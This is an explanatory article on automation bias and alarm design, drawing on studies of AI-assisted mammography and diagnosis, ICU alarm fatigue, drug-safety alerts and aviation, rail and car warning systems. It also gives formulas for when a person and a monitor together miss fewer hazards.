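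Hernström and colleagues think giving radiologists the AI's information may partly explain the larger gain, but the studies also used different software. Gains in routine screening elsewhere fall between those in the two studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark. In Germany, the rate was 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it.

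### Doctors and language models

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though everyone had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

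Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This differs from the cooperation experiment, where only the AI label had a clear effect. Physicians are used to consulting specialists, so they may trust a human expert more than people playing a game with strangers do.

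Doctors can also underuse good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not examine why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

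Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. They need to be able to tell which suggestions are wrong, and Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as making one.

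## False alarms and ignored warnings

People can also trust a monitor too little. When most of its alarms are false, they may respond slowly, stop noticing the alarms or switch the monitor off, and then miss a real hazard. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare enough.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a scanner at a sorting office checks 100,000 parcels for dangerous goods, and one parcel in 1,000 contains some. The scanner detects 99 percent of the dangerous parcels and flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It flags 99 of the 100 dangerous parcels, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 5,094 alarms, about 2 percent, are real, so staff have to open about 51 parcels for each dangerous one they find.

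Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of cases with a hazard, H the detection rate, and F the share of safe cases that set off an alarm. Real alarms then make up p × H of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × F, so:

share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

For the scanner, this is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 0.019.

The alarm is still useful, because a flagged parcel is about 19 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. The absence of an alarm is even more informative, since only one of the 94,906 parcels the scanner lets through is dangerous.

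Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise that share to about 17 percent. Keeping the 5 percent rate but scanning only a group of parcels in which one in 100 is dangerous would have the same effect.

### Where to set the threshold

The scanner's maker could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the scanner would then miss more dangerous parcels. In the standard version of signal detection theory, this scanner has a sensitivity (d′) of about 4. If the maker raises the threshold until only one safe parcel in 1,000 sets off an alarm, the detection rate falls from 99 to about 81 percent. Nearly half of the alarms are real, but 19 dangerous parcels get through instead of one.

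The lower threshold therefore catches 18 more dangerous parcels but raises about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 270 for each extra catch. If opening a parcel takes two minutes, each extra catch takes nine hours of work. This is worth it if the parcel could start a fire on a cargo plane, but probably not if it could only leak ink. Designers of safety alarms accept many false alarms because a miss usually does far more harm. Wiener and Curry took this view of ground-proximity warnings, which they rated very favorably on balance, although pilots often complained about false alarms.

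But this calculation assumes that staff open every flagged parcel. If they get so used to false alarms that they skip more than about 18 percent of flagged parcels, they will find fewer dangerous ones than if they used the higher threshold and opened every flagged parcel. Someone who has to approve dozens of harmless actions by an AI agent may start skipping checks in the same way.

### The Denver take-off

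Obeying a false alarm can also harm people. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was accelerating along the runway at Denver and had reached about 150 knots, the speed at which the nose lifts. The control column then began to shake and clack to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The airspeed and the aircraft's angle looked normal, but the crew abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was badly damaged. Some passengers were injured, but none died.

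Randle, Larsen and Williams (1980), in *Some Human Factors Issues in the Development and Evaluation of Cockpit Alerting*, describe what appears to be the same accident. The continuous warning convinced the pilot that the aircraft would not fly. Investigators later examined the warning system's parts and found no sign of a malfunction.

Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, so they had some reason to ignore this one. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat it as real. Stopping meant an almost certain accident that people would probably survive, while continuing could have meant taking off in an aircraft that couldn't fly. Even a warning that is usually false can be worth obeying if ignoring a real one would be bad enough. Wiener and Curry added that if the system had made this decision automatically, the choice would have belonged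 to "some distant software designer". They left readers to decide whether that was comforting.

Pilots of the same period had learned to ignore another alert, which sounded both when the aircraft approached its assigned altitude and when it strayed from it. In a report that Randle and colleagues cite, a pilot estimated that each pilot heard it about 360 times a month in normal operation. At that rate, a pilot who made one altitude error every six months would hear the alert about 2,000 times for each time it mattered. In 1977 the US Federal Aviation Administration changed its rules so that the sound could stay off during a normal approach to the assigned altitude, but the alert still had to warn of deviations afterwards.

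### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A parent who gets up when the baby monitor makes a noise is complying with it, and one who sleeps because it is quiet is relying on it.

In principle, people should decide whether to comply with an alarm by how often alarms are real, and whether to rely on silence by how often silence means safety. These are separate decisions, so staff at the sorting office could reasonably doubt every alarm and still trust the scanner's silence completely. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

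Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people don't fully separate compliance from reliance. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Some had no help, and others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was always right. Another caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

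Students whose aid raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds, so the misses had not affected their compliance. But false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. When the aid that raised them was silent, students tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Students with the false-alarm aid were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

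The groups had only about eight people each, and both faulty aids were wrong in 40 percent of trials, far more often than most people would tolerate. One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so conclude that the whole system is bad.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both kinds of mistake equally easy to notice. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the system predicted a 3 and a green one if it didn't. After answering, they learned whether they were right. When 25 percent of the red cues were wrong, the students gave no measurable weight to the green cues, although 90 percent of those were right. They did use the green cues when only 5 percent of the red ones were wrong. But the accuracy of the green cues had no clear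 effect on how much the students used the red ones.

Noticing false alarms more easily is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves. The students also trusted the system too little overall and would have done better by simply following the cues.

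Other experiments give less consistent results. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, but compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. By contrast, Meyer found in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that students never entirely stopped responding to warnings that carried no information. Students found these warnings hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging. How people respond to an alarm is therefore hard to predict from its accuracy alone.

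### Alarms in intensive care

In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American medical center. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The federal agency that investigated the death attributed it partly to alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, especially when most are false or unimportant.

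*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false.

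A single patient produced 45 percent of the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others would still have been false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal without treatment, were false, compared with 95 percent of those for a slower rhythm that needs no treatment. The manufacturer had set the alarm for the slower rhythm to show only a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible.

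Many real alarms didn't call for action either. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes dangerous heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 of these alarms were for real episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the usual threshold for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who learned from experience that these alarms rarely mattered would be right, but would find it harder to respond quickly to the few that did.

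Some of the false alarms could have been avoided without making the monitors less sensitive to real emergencies. Brushing one's teeth can look like a deadly rhythm on most of a monitor's electrical channels while another channel clearly shows a normal heartbeat, so Drew and colleagues recommended that monitors use all the available channels. Staff could also have adjusted the settings for individual patients. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, many of them because the patient's usual heart rate was around the hospital's limit of 130.

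More recent publications cite similar or higher figures from earlier studies. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites an average of 350 per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital. These totals are hard to compare because they depend on what the researchers counted. Drew and colleagues' figure would have been about 1,250 if they had included silent messages. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), intensive care nurses spend 35 percent of their working time responding to alarms.

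Drew and colleagues did not record how staff responded to the real alarms, so their high count doesn't show that nurses are missing emergencies.

### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software makes responses to alerts easier to measure because it records whether a doctor changes an order after an alert. A review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts.

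Many of these overrides were correct, although the rates are often taken as evidence of alert fatigue. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or may accept the risk and plan to watch for side effects. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. For alerts about interactions between drugs, the range was 0 to 95 percent, so one hospital's figure may be a poor guide to another's. All five of the studies that also looked at harm to patients found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

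*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* gives another reason not to assume that people override alerts because they aren't paying attention. Doctors in an emergency department overrode 64 percent of 102,887 alerts, but they overrode a smaller share for the most urgent patients (57 percent) than for the least urgent (69 percent). They may have taken more care when more was at stake, although the alerts may also have differed between the two groups.

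However, doctors may not be paying attention even if most of their overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 355 of them, and 340 of those overrides (96 percent) were justified. But only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of these, more than half.

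Park and colleagues judged 353 of the 382 responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 354 times. The real doctors were more selective, overriding 54 percent of the relevant alerts and 96 percent of the irrelevant ones. But no one could have learned this from their override rate or their share of justified overrides. A hospital needs to know how often doctors act on relevant alerts, so someone has to go through patients' records to identify them.

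The exact percentages are uncertain. Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, which probably lowered the share of relevant alerts, and the reviewers agreed only modestly about which responses were appropriate. In the same study, doctors often canceled an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. Software that records only the cancellation would count this as heeding the alert.

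If irrelevant alerts lead doctors to ignore relevant ones, removing the irrelevant alerts should make prescribing safer. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*). The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk combinations of drugs. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the change reduced the number of high-risk combinations given to patients by 12 percent (plausible range 5 to 18 percent).

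This result is encouraging because doctors gave fewer dangerous combinations even though the new software warned about fewer combinations than a standard system would. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial added alerts there. The 12 percent figure therefore combines the effect of adding relevant alerts with the effect of removing irrelevant ones.

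## How to calculate whether a person and a monitor together miss less

A monitor can make people less attentive and still be worth having. To find out whether it is, its owners need to compare the hazards that people catch alone with those that people and the monitor catch together.

Suppose a bookkeeper who checks invoices by hand catches 80 of every 100 wrong ones. Her firm buys a program that catches 70 of them. She then reads less carefully and catches only 9 of the other 30. Together they catch 79 and miss 21, one more than she missed alone.

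### The formula

Let v0 be the unaided person's detection rate, r the monitor's detection rate, and v1 the person's detection rate on hazards that the monitor misses. The monitor catches a share r of all hazards and leaves 1 − r, of which the person catches v1. So:

share caught together = r + (1 − r)v1

Delegation improves detection if this exceeds v0. Solving for v1 shows how attentive the person has to remain:

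v1 > (v0 − r) / (1 − r)

The bookkeeper would have to find just over a third of the wrong invoices that the program misses. If the program caught 85 percent instead of 70, the right-hand side would be negative, and the firm would catch more wrong invoices even if she stopped checking invoices altogether. The same is true whenever r exceeds v0, provided that somebody acts on the monitor's warnings.

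### Numbers from the engine gauges

The complacency experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993 provides values for r and v1. People working with a consistent computer caught 33 percent of the faults it missed. That figure pools the better and worse versions of the computer, so the table below uses it for both. The value for v0 comes from *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers on the same line of research, which gives a detection rate of about 75 percent when people monitored the gauges by hand.

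| Computer | Faults the computer caught | Share of its misses that people caught | Caught together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 75% |
| Consistent, better | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Consistent, worse | 56% | 33% | 71% |
| Alternating between the two | 72% on average | 82% | 95% |

The better computer raised detection from 75 to 92 percent, even though people failed to catch two-thirds of the faults it missed. The worse computer seems to have lowered detection slightly, but the loss may not be real, since it is less than one fault in 16 and comes from a group of only six people. To keep detection from falling, that group would have had to catch 43 percent of the faults their computer missed.

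The alternating computer missed more than twice as many faults as the better of the two consistent computers, but people working with it caught so many of its misses that person and computer together caught slightly more faults. Keeping people attentive can therefore reduce missed faults as much as using a better monitor.

The 75 percent is an imperfect baseline. People practised by hand for only ten minutes and were told to give all three tasks equal attention. The researchers later told them to focus on the two tasks other than the gauges, so some of the fall from 75 to 33 percent may be due to the new instructions. People might also have done worse than 75 percent if they had watched the gauges by hand for two hours, and both computers would look better against that lower baseline.

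Experienced pilots' attention fell less. In a comparison that Morrison includes, eight pilots caught about 70 percent of faults when working by hand and about 55 percent of the faults that the automation missed. At those rates, a computer that caught only nine of every 16 faults would have raised the share that pilot and computer caught together to about 80 percent.

### Misses that people and machines share

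The hazards that a monitor misses may also be harder than average for people to notice. Suppose an inspector looks for cracks in photographs of a bridge. Of 100 cracks, 80 are clear and 20 are blurred. She finds 95 percent of the clear ones and 40 percent of the blurred ones, or 84 in all. A program finds all the clear ones and half of the blurred ones, or 90 in all.

The ten cracks that the program missed are all blurred, so she finds only four of them, even if she looks as carefully as ever. Together, she and the program miss six. If she found 84 percent of the ten, they would miss fewer than two.

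The engine experiment avoided this problem because a script determined which faults the computer would miss, so those faults were no harder to see than the others. Real monitors often fail on unusual or unclear cases, so a value of v1 from such an experiment may be too optimistic. A monitor may also miss cases that a person finds easy. For example, a pharmacist can easily read a typed note that prescribing software ignores, and may therefore catch most of what the software misses.

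The only way to find out is to test people on cases the monitor actually missed, with and without its help. In the small British mammogram study, people without prompts detected 71 percent of the cancers the monitor had left unmarked, which shows how hard those cancers were to find. With prompts, detection fell to 39 percent, and that drop is the effect of the prompts.

Reduced attention adds (1 − r)(u − v1) to the share of hazards that get through, where u is the rate at which people working without the monitor would catch the hazards it misses.

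### Hazards of unequal severity

A monitor can also catch more hazards and still increase the total harm. For example, a caretaker might be responsible for several old apartment buildings that have 90 water leaks and 10 gas leaks over a few years. On average, a missed water leak costs $500 and a missed gas leak costs $20,000. The caretaker walks round the buildings every day and so finds 63 of the water leaks and 9 of the gas leaks in time.

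The owner then installs water sensors. They catch 81 of the 90 water leaks, and the caretaker finds three more. But the caretaker now walks round less often and finds only six of the gas leaks. The detection rate for all leaks has risen from 72 to 90 percent. To calculate the harm, the owner has to multiply the number of missed leaks of each kind by the cost of missing one:

before: 27 × $500 + 1 × $20,000 = $33,500

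after: 6 × $500 + 4 × $20,000 = $83,000

The sensors prevent $10,500 of water damage, about half the cost of one missed gas leak, so they are worth having only if the caretaker keeps detecting more than about 85 percent of gas leaks. The owner could ensure this by installing gas sensors too, or by insisting on the daily rounds.

Unforeseen hazards cause a similar problem, because a supplier can measure r only for the kinds of hazard it knows about. For a new kind, r may be zero, which leaves only people, who are now less attentive than before. Parasuraman and colleagues simulated an extreme case by switching off the computer's fault detection for the last 20 minutes. They thought complacency could limit performance after such a breakdown even if the computer had previously caught 99 to 100 percent of faults. A monitor's yearly average can look excellent even if it stopped working one afternoon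 and nearly all the misses happened then.

### False alarms, new errors and saved time

The formula covers only real hazards, but a monitor can also cause harm when there is no hazard, as when a pharmacist cuts a correct dose because of a mistaken warning. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on automation bias with a focus on health care. Most studies found that decision aids improved performance overall, but the studies often did not account for the new errors that the aids could introduce. A full calculation has to include the harm from those errors and the time people spend on false alarms, as well as the harm from missed hazards.

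The calculation should also subtract the value of any time or attention people save. In the Navy experiments, having the computer watch the gauges improved people's performance on the other two tasks by 0.27 standard deviations, according to Morrison. A pilot might reasonably accept one more missed gauge fault in exchange for flying more accurately. The caretaker's employer could also benefit overall if the caretaker used the hours no longer spent looking for water leaks to check the gas pipes.

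### When people don't act on correct warnings

If people act on only a share c of the monitor's correct warnings, the formula becomes:

share caught together = rc + (1 − r)v1

If a hazard gets through whenever someone dismisses a correct warning about it, it is no longer enough for r to exceed v0. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors wrongly overrode 15 of 28 relevant drug alerts, so c was about 0.46. At that response rate, warnings from a monitor that detected 90 percent of hazards would prevent only about 42 percent of them.

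In laboratory experiments, people also give too little weight to good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a judgment and a level of certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, which means it was right about 93 percent of the time if it recognised signals and non-signals equally well.

Suppose someone working alone has a d′ of 1.5 and is right 77 percent of the time. If their errors are independent of those of the aid, which has a d′ of 3, the best possible combination of the two has a d′ of √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.35, and is right about 95 percent of the time. If the person tossed a coin to decide whose judgment to use, they would be right about 85 percent of the time. The real participants performed close to the least efficient of the models the researchers tested, and they combined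 information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarizes evidence that people do better with a highly reliable aid than without one, but not as well as they would if they depended on it completely.

### The 70 percent estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. People generally did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 percent, though the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 84 percent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75 percent and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

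Solving the original formula for r helps to explain why there is a threshold and why it varies:

r > (v0 − v1) / (1 − v1)

Using the non-pilots' figures from the engine experiment, the computer would have to catch at least 63 percent of faults to be worth having. The threshold drops to 33 percent with the pilots' figures, because the pilots kept checking. An aid that catches well under 70 percent of problems can also be useful if the task is very hard for people. For example, if people alone find only 40 percent of hazards, an aid that finds 50 percent is an improvement even if they stop looking. A weak aid may also help if it uses information that its users don't have.

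The 70 percent figure is especially misleading for rare hazards. In these studies, reliability generally means the share of all the aid's judgments that are right, including those about safe cases, so it is not the same as r. If one parcel in 1,000 is dangerous, a scanner that never sounds is 99.9 percent reliable but misses every dangerous parcel. A scanner that correctly identifies 75 percent of dangerous parcels and 75 percent of safe ones would meet the 70 percent threshold, but staff would have to open about a quarter of all parcels.

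### When inattention stops mattering

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that complacency does little harm once a system is dependable enough. Drivers, for example, pay no attention to whether an automatic transmission is choosing the right gear, and this hardly ever matters. In the researchers' view, people watch a poor system closely because they don't trust it, so the danger is greatest when a system works well enough for people to stop checking it but still makes mistakes.

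Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, with few exceptions, organizations should not use a system for high-stakes decisions unless it makes them significantly better than people do. If no system is good enough to make the whole decision, they recommend giving the machine only the parts it does dependably and having people do the rest themselves instead of supervising the machine.

Their main example is New Zealand's accident compensation agency, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. The agency planned to let software accept simple claims but not decline any, and staff would decide the rest. A mistake by the software might therefore cost the agency money, but couldn't deny an injured person compensation. This safeguard depends on limiting the harm from mistakes as well as on the software's accuracy. Accuracy could be misleading here, because software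 that accepted every claim would match the usual outcome 96 percent of the time.

The formula for the extra misses caused by reduced attention, (1 − r)(u − v1), supports part of their argument. If u is 0.75 and v1 is 0.33, reduced attention adds about five misses per 100 hazards when the monitor catches 87.5 percent of them, but fewer than 0.5 per 100 when it catches 99 percent.

However, Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard, though a system can be better than human and still far from perfect. They cite software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for legal experts. A monitor that catches 75 percent of hazards when people catch 60 percent is better than human but still misses a quarter of them. If people stayed attentive and caught 60 percent of the hazards it missed, the total caught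 would be 90 percent. If they stopped looking, the total would be 75 percent, so their inattention would let through 15 more hazards in every 100.

People in the engine experiment showed no clear sign of checking the worse computer more, which also casts doubt on the idea that poor systems keep people alert. It would be risky to rely on people's distrust of a bad monitor to make up for its failures. Zerilli and colleagues themselves urge great caution about using such systems when the stakes are high.

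A system that meets their standard at first may later fall below it, and people can be wrong about whether it ever met the standard. Zerilli and colleagues mention a system in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years before someone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system. So even if people stop checking a monitor because r is high, someone still needs to test a sample of its decisions, including cases where it gave no warning.

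## Warning and automatic-stop systems in aircraft, ships, trains and cars

Transport accident records cover decades before and after automated monitors became common, so they can help show whether people and monitors together miss less outside the laboratory than people alone. Most of these monitors back up a person who is flying or driving.

### Ground-proximity warnings

In the early 1970s, airline crews repeatedly flew working aircraft into mountains, water or flat ground without realising they were about to crash. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. Later that month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule requiring large airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system.

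The system measures height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* lists five situations that trigger a warning: the aircraft is descending too fast, closing on the ground too fast, losing height after take-off, flying low without being set up to land, or dropping below the radio beam that leads to the runway. A light comes on and the pilots hear "whoop whoop, pull up", but they still have to make the aircraft climb themselves.

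Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, reported 17 of these accidents from 1971 to 1975 and two from 1976 to 1980, among airline accidents in the United States and those of US airlines abroad. They put the probability of such a large decline happening by chance at less than seven in a million.

That figure overstates the evidence against chance. It matches a calculation that treats 17 as the true long-run average, although the 17 was itself partly luck. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, each of the 19 accidents would have been equally likely to fall in either, and the probability of two or fewer in the second period would be about 1 in 2,700. In addition, regulators acted because the early 1970s had been unusually bad, and a better period tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever anyone does. Even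 so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

The cockpit warning's share of the credit is harder to determine, because in the same years air traffic control centers began using a computer system that alerts controllers when radar shows an aircraft too low. To learn what each system had done, Porter and Loomis read reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a national safety database. One system or the other had worked properly in 24 dangerous incidents and had given the first warning in 18 of them. Porter and Loomis judged that six of these would have ended in disaster without it, three for each system.

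In one incident, a crew's main altimeter showed the 11,000 feet they had been instructed to fly at when the "pull up" warning sounded. The air pressure was unusually low, so the aircraft was actually 1,400 feet lower. It came within about 800 feet of the ground before it climbed. The warning helped because it used a different measurement, whereas the crew could have watched the main altimeter perfectly without noticing the problem.

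The system also caught mistakes by air traffic controllers, who made about two-thirds of the human errors in these reports. Their most common error was directing an aircraft below the minimum safe altitude for radar guidance. Pilots generally couldn't look up those minimums, so they had to trust the instruction.

People also sometimes caught what the machines missed. In one case, the ground-based alarm failed to sound, but a controller noticed that a large four-engine aircraft was 200 feet too low three miles from the runway. Witnesses said the aircraft missed a historical society's building by about 100 feet.

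A warning is no use if nobody acts on it. In one of the two crashes between 1976 and 1980, the crew ignored the alarm. Wiener and Curry describe an approach to Rochester, New York, in 1978 in which the system warned three times. The captain carried on and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast. The aircraft ran off the far end, and one person was seriously injured. (False alarms had given pilots some reason for doubt, but *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) found no evidence that they had caused an accident.)

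### Terrain maps

An altimeter that points straight down can't detect a steep slope ahead. NBAA, the American business aviation association, calls this the original system's "blind spot". In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane had the required equipment, but the warning came too late.

A successor introduced in 1996 compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the world's terrain. It can warn the crew about a minute before impact, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It also keeps checking for terrain when the aircraft is set up to land, which matters because many crashes into terrain happen close to an airport. In *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the FAA required this kind of equipment on most turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. The FAA cited two studies which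 found that the equipment could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the terrain accidents they examined. Those estimates cover what a warning could have prevented, but a real crew might still have ignored it.

*A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) reports changes in both crash rates and aircraft equipment. Over 20 years, the rate of fatal terrain crashes fell by 94 percent, and the share of flights in aircraft with both terrain-mapping warnings and computerized flight management rose from 68 to 99 percent.

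The spread of this equipment probably explains much of the fall, but not all of it. To explain all of it, aircraft with the equipment would need to have about a hundredth of the risk of those without it. Airbus also finds that the generation of jets that introduced these systems has an 87 percent lower rate of fatal terrain crashes than the generation before. If the equipment caused that whole difference, its spread from 68 to 99 percent of flights would have reduced crashes by about two-thirds.

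This calculation is rough. Airbus averages accident rates over ten years, so its starting point reflects the late 1990s, when fewer aircraft had the equipment. The newer jets also had better navigation displays, and airlines may have flown them on safer routes. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison because it sells new aircraft. Still, the size of the fall, the plausible mechanism and the particular incidents in which the warning came first are together good evidence that the backstop works.

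### Train protection

British railways had a warning system for decades before they had one that could reliably stop a train. The Automatic Warning System rings a bell in the cab as a train approaches a green signal and sounds a horn for a yellow or red one. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. But pressing the button shows only that the driver has responded to the horn, and the horn sounds the same for "prepare to stop" as for "stop". A driver on a busy line may press the button dozens of times in a shift without needing to stop.

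In October 1999 a driver at Ladbroke Grove, in west London, pressed the button to acknowledge the warning and then passed a red signal. His train collided with an express, and 31 people died. Two years earlier, seven people had died at Southall after a driver passed a red signal in a train whose warning system was switched off because of a fault.

Britain's railways had installed the Train Protection and Warning System at their most important signals by the end of 2003. Transmitters between the rails detect a train that is approaching a red signal too fast or has already passed it, and the train's brakes then come on whatever the driver does. The system can't always stop a train before the signal, but it is meant to stop most trains before they reach the point where they could hit another.

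In the ten years to the end of 2003, collisions after drivers passed red signals killed 44 people at Cowden, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. No such collision killed anyone in the next ten years. This is encouraging, but four accidents are a small sample. Even if the risk had not changed, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four would fall in the first decade. Railways also improved driver training and moved signals that were hard to see. The best reason to credit the new system is that it directly addresses what went wrong at Ladbroke Grove, where a driver acknowledged a warning and kept going.

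### Automatic emergency braking

Rear-end car crashes are common enough to allow much more precise estimates. Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and brakes to avoid it or make it less severe. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, measured the system's effect in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025). The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

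Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often. The reduction was 46 percent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for those from 2021 to 2023. In a follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS found a 55.3 percent reduction for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

PARTS compared crashes that emergency braking should prevent with crashes it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Comparing total crashes would be misleading because newer cars may cover different distances on different roads. Suppose cars without the system run into another car 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the system run into another car only 51 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. PARTS also adjusted for differences such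 as the driver's age and the speed limit.

This method overstates the system's benefit if cars that brake suddenly are hit from behind more often. If such crashes rose by 10 percent, for example, the true reduction would be about 44 percent instead of 49, which would still be large.

The estimate already includes the effect of any drop in drivers' attention because the car can brake for them. If attention does drop, the system prevents enough crashes to outweigh that effect. In the earlier formula, drivers and brakes together miss about half as many of these hazards as drivers do alone. PARTS recorded whether a car was built with the system but not whether it was switched on, so the effect may be larger when it is on. All of the cars also had a collision warning, so the 49 percent includes crashes that drivers avoided by reacting to the warning.

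Emergency braking works much less well for pedestrians and cyclists. The version designed to detect them reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside cars by 8.5 percent. The estimated reduction in fatal or serious injuries was 10 percent, but there were too few crashes to be confident of any reduction.

### When the backup becomes the only check

Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 when operators come to treat a warning device as their main protection instead of a backup. This can happen because people rely on the device, or because the other checks fail without anyone noticing.

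Before Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed near Miami in 1972, the crew were working on the landing-gear light and nobody was watching the altitude, so the altitude alert was the only check in the cockpit. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, the alert sounded for half a second when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet. It came from a speaker at the flight engineer's position, but the engineer had gone below to look at the landing gear. The aircraft hit the ground about a minute and a half later, killing 101 people.

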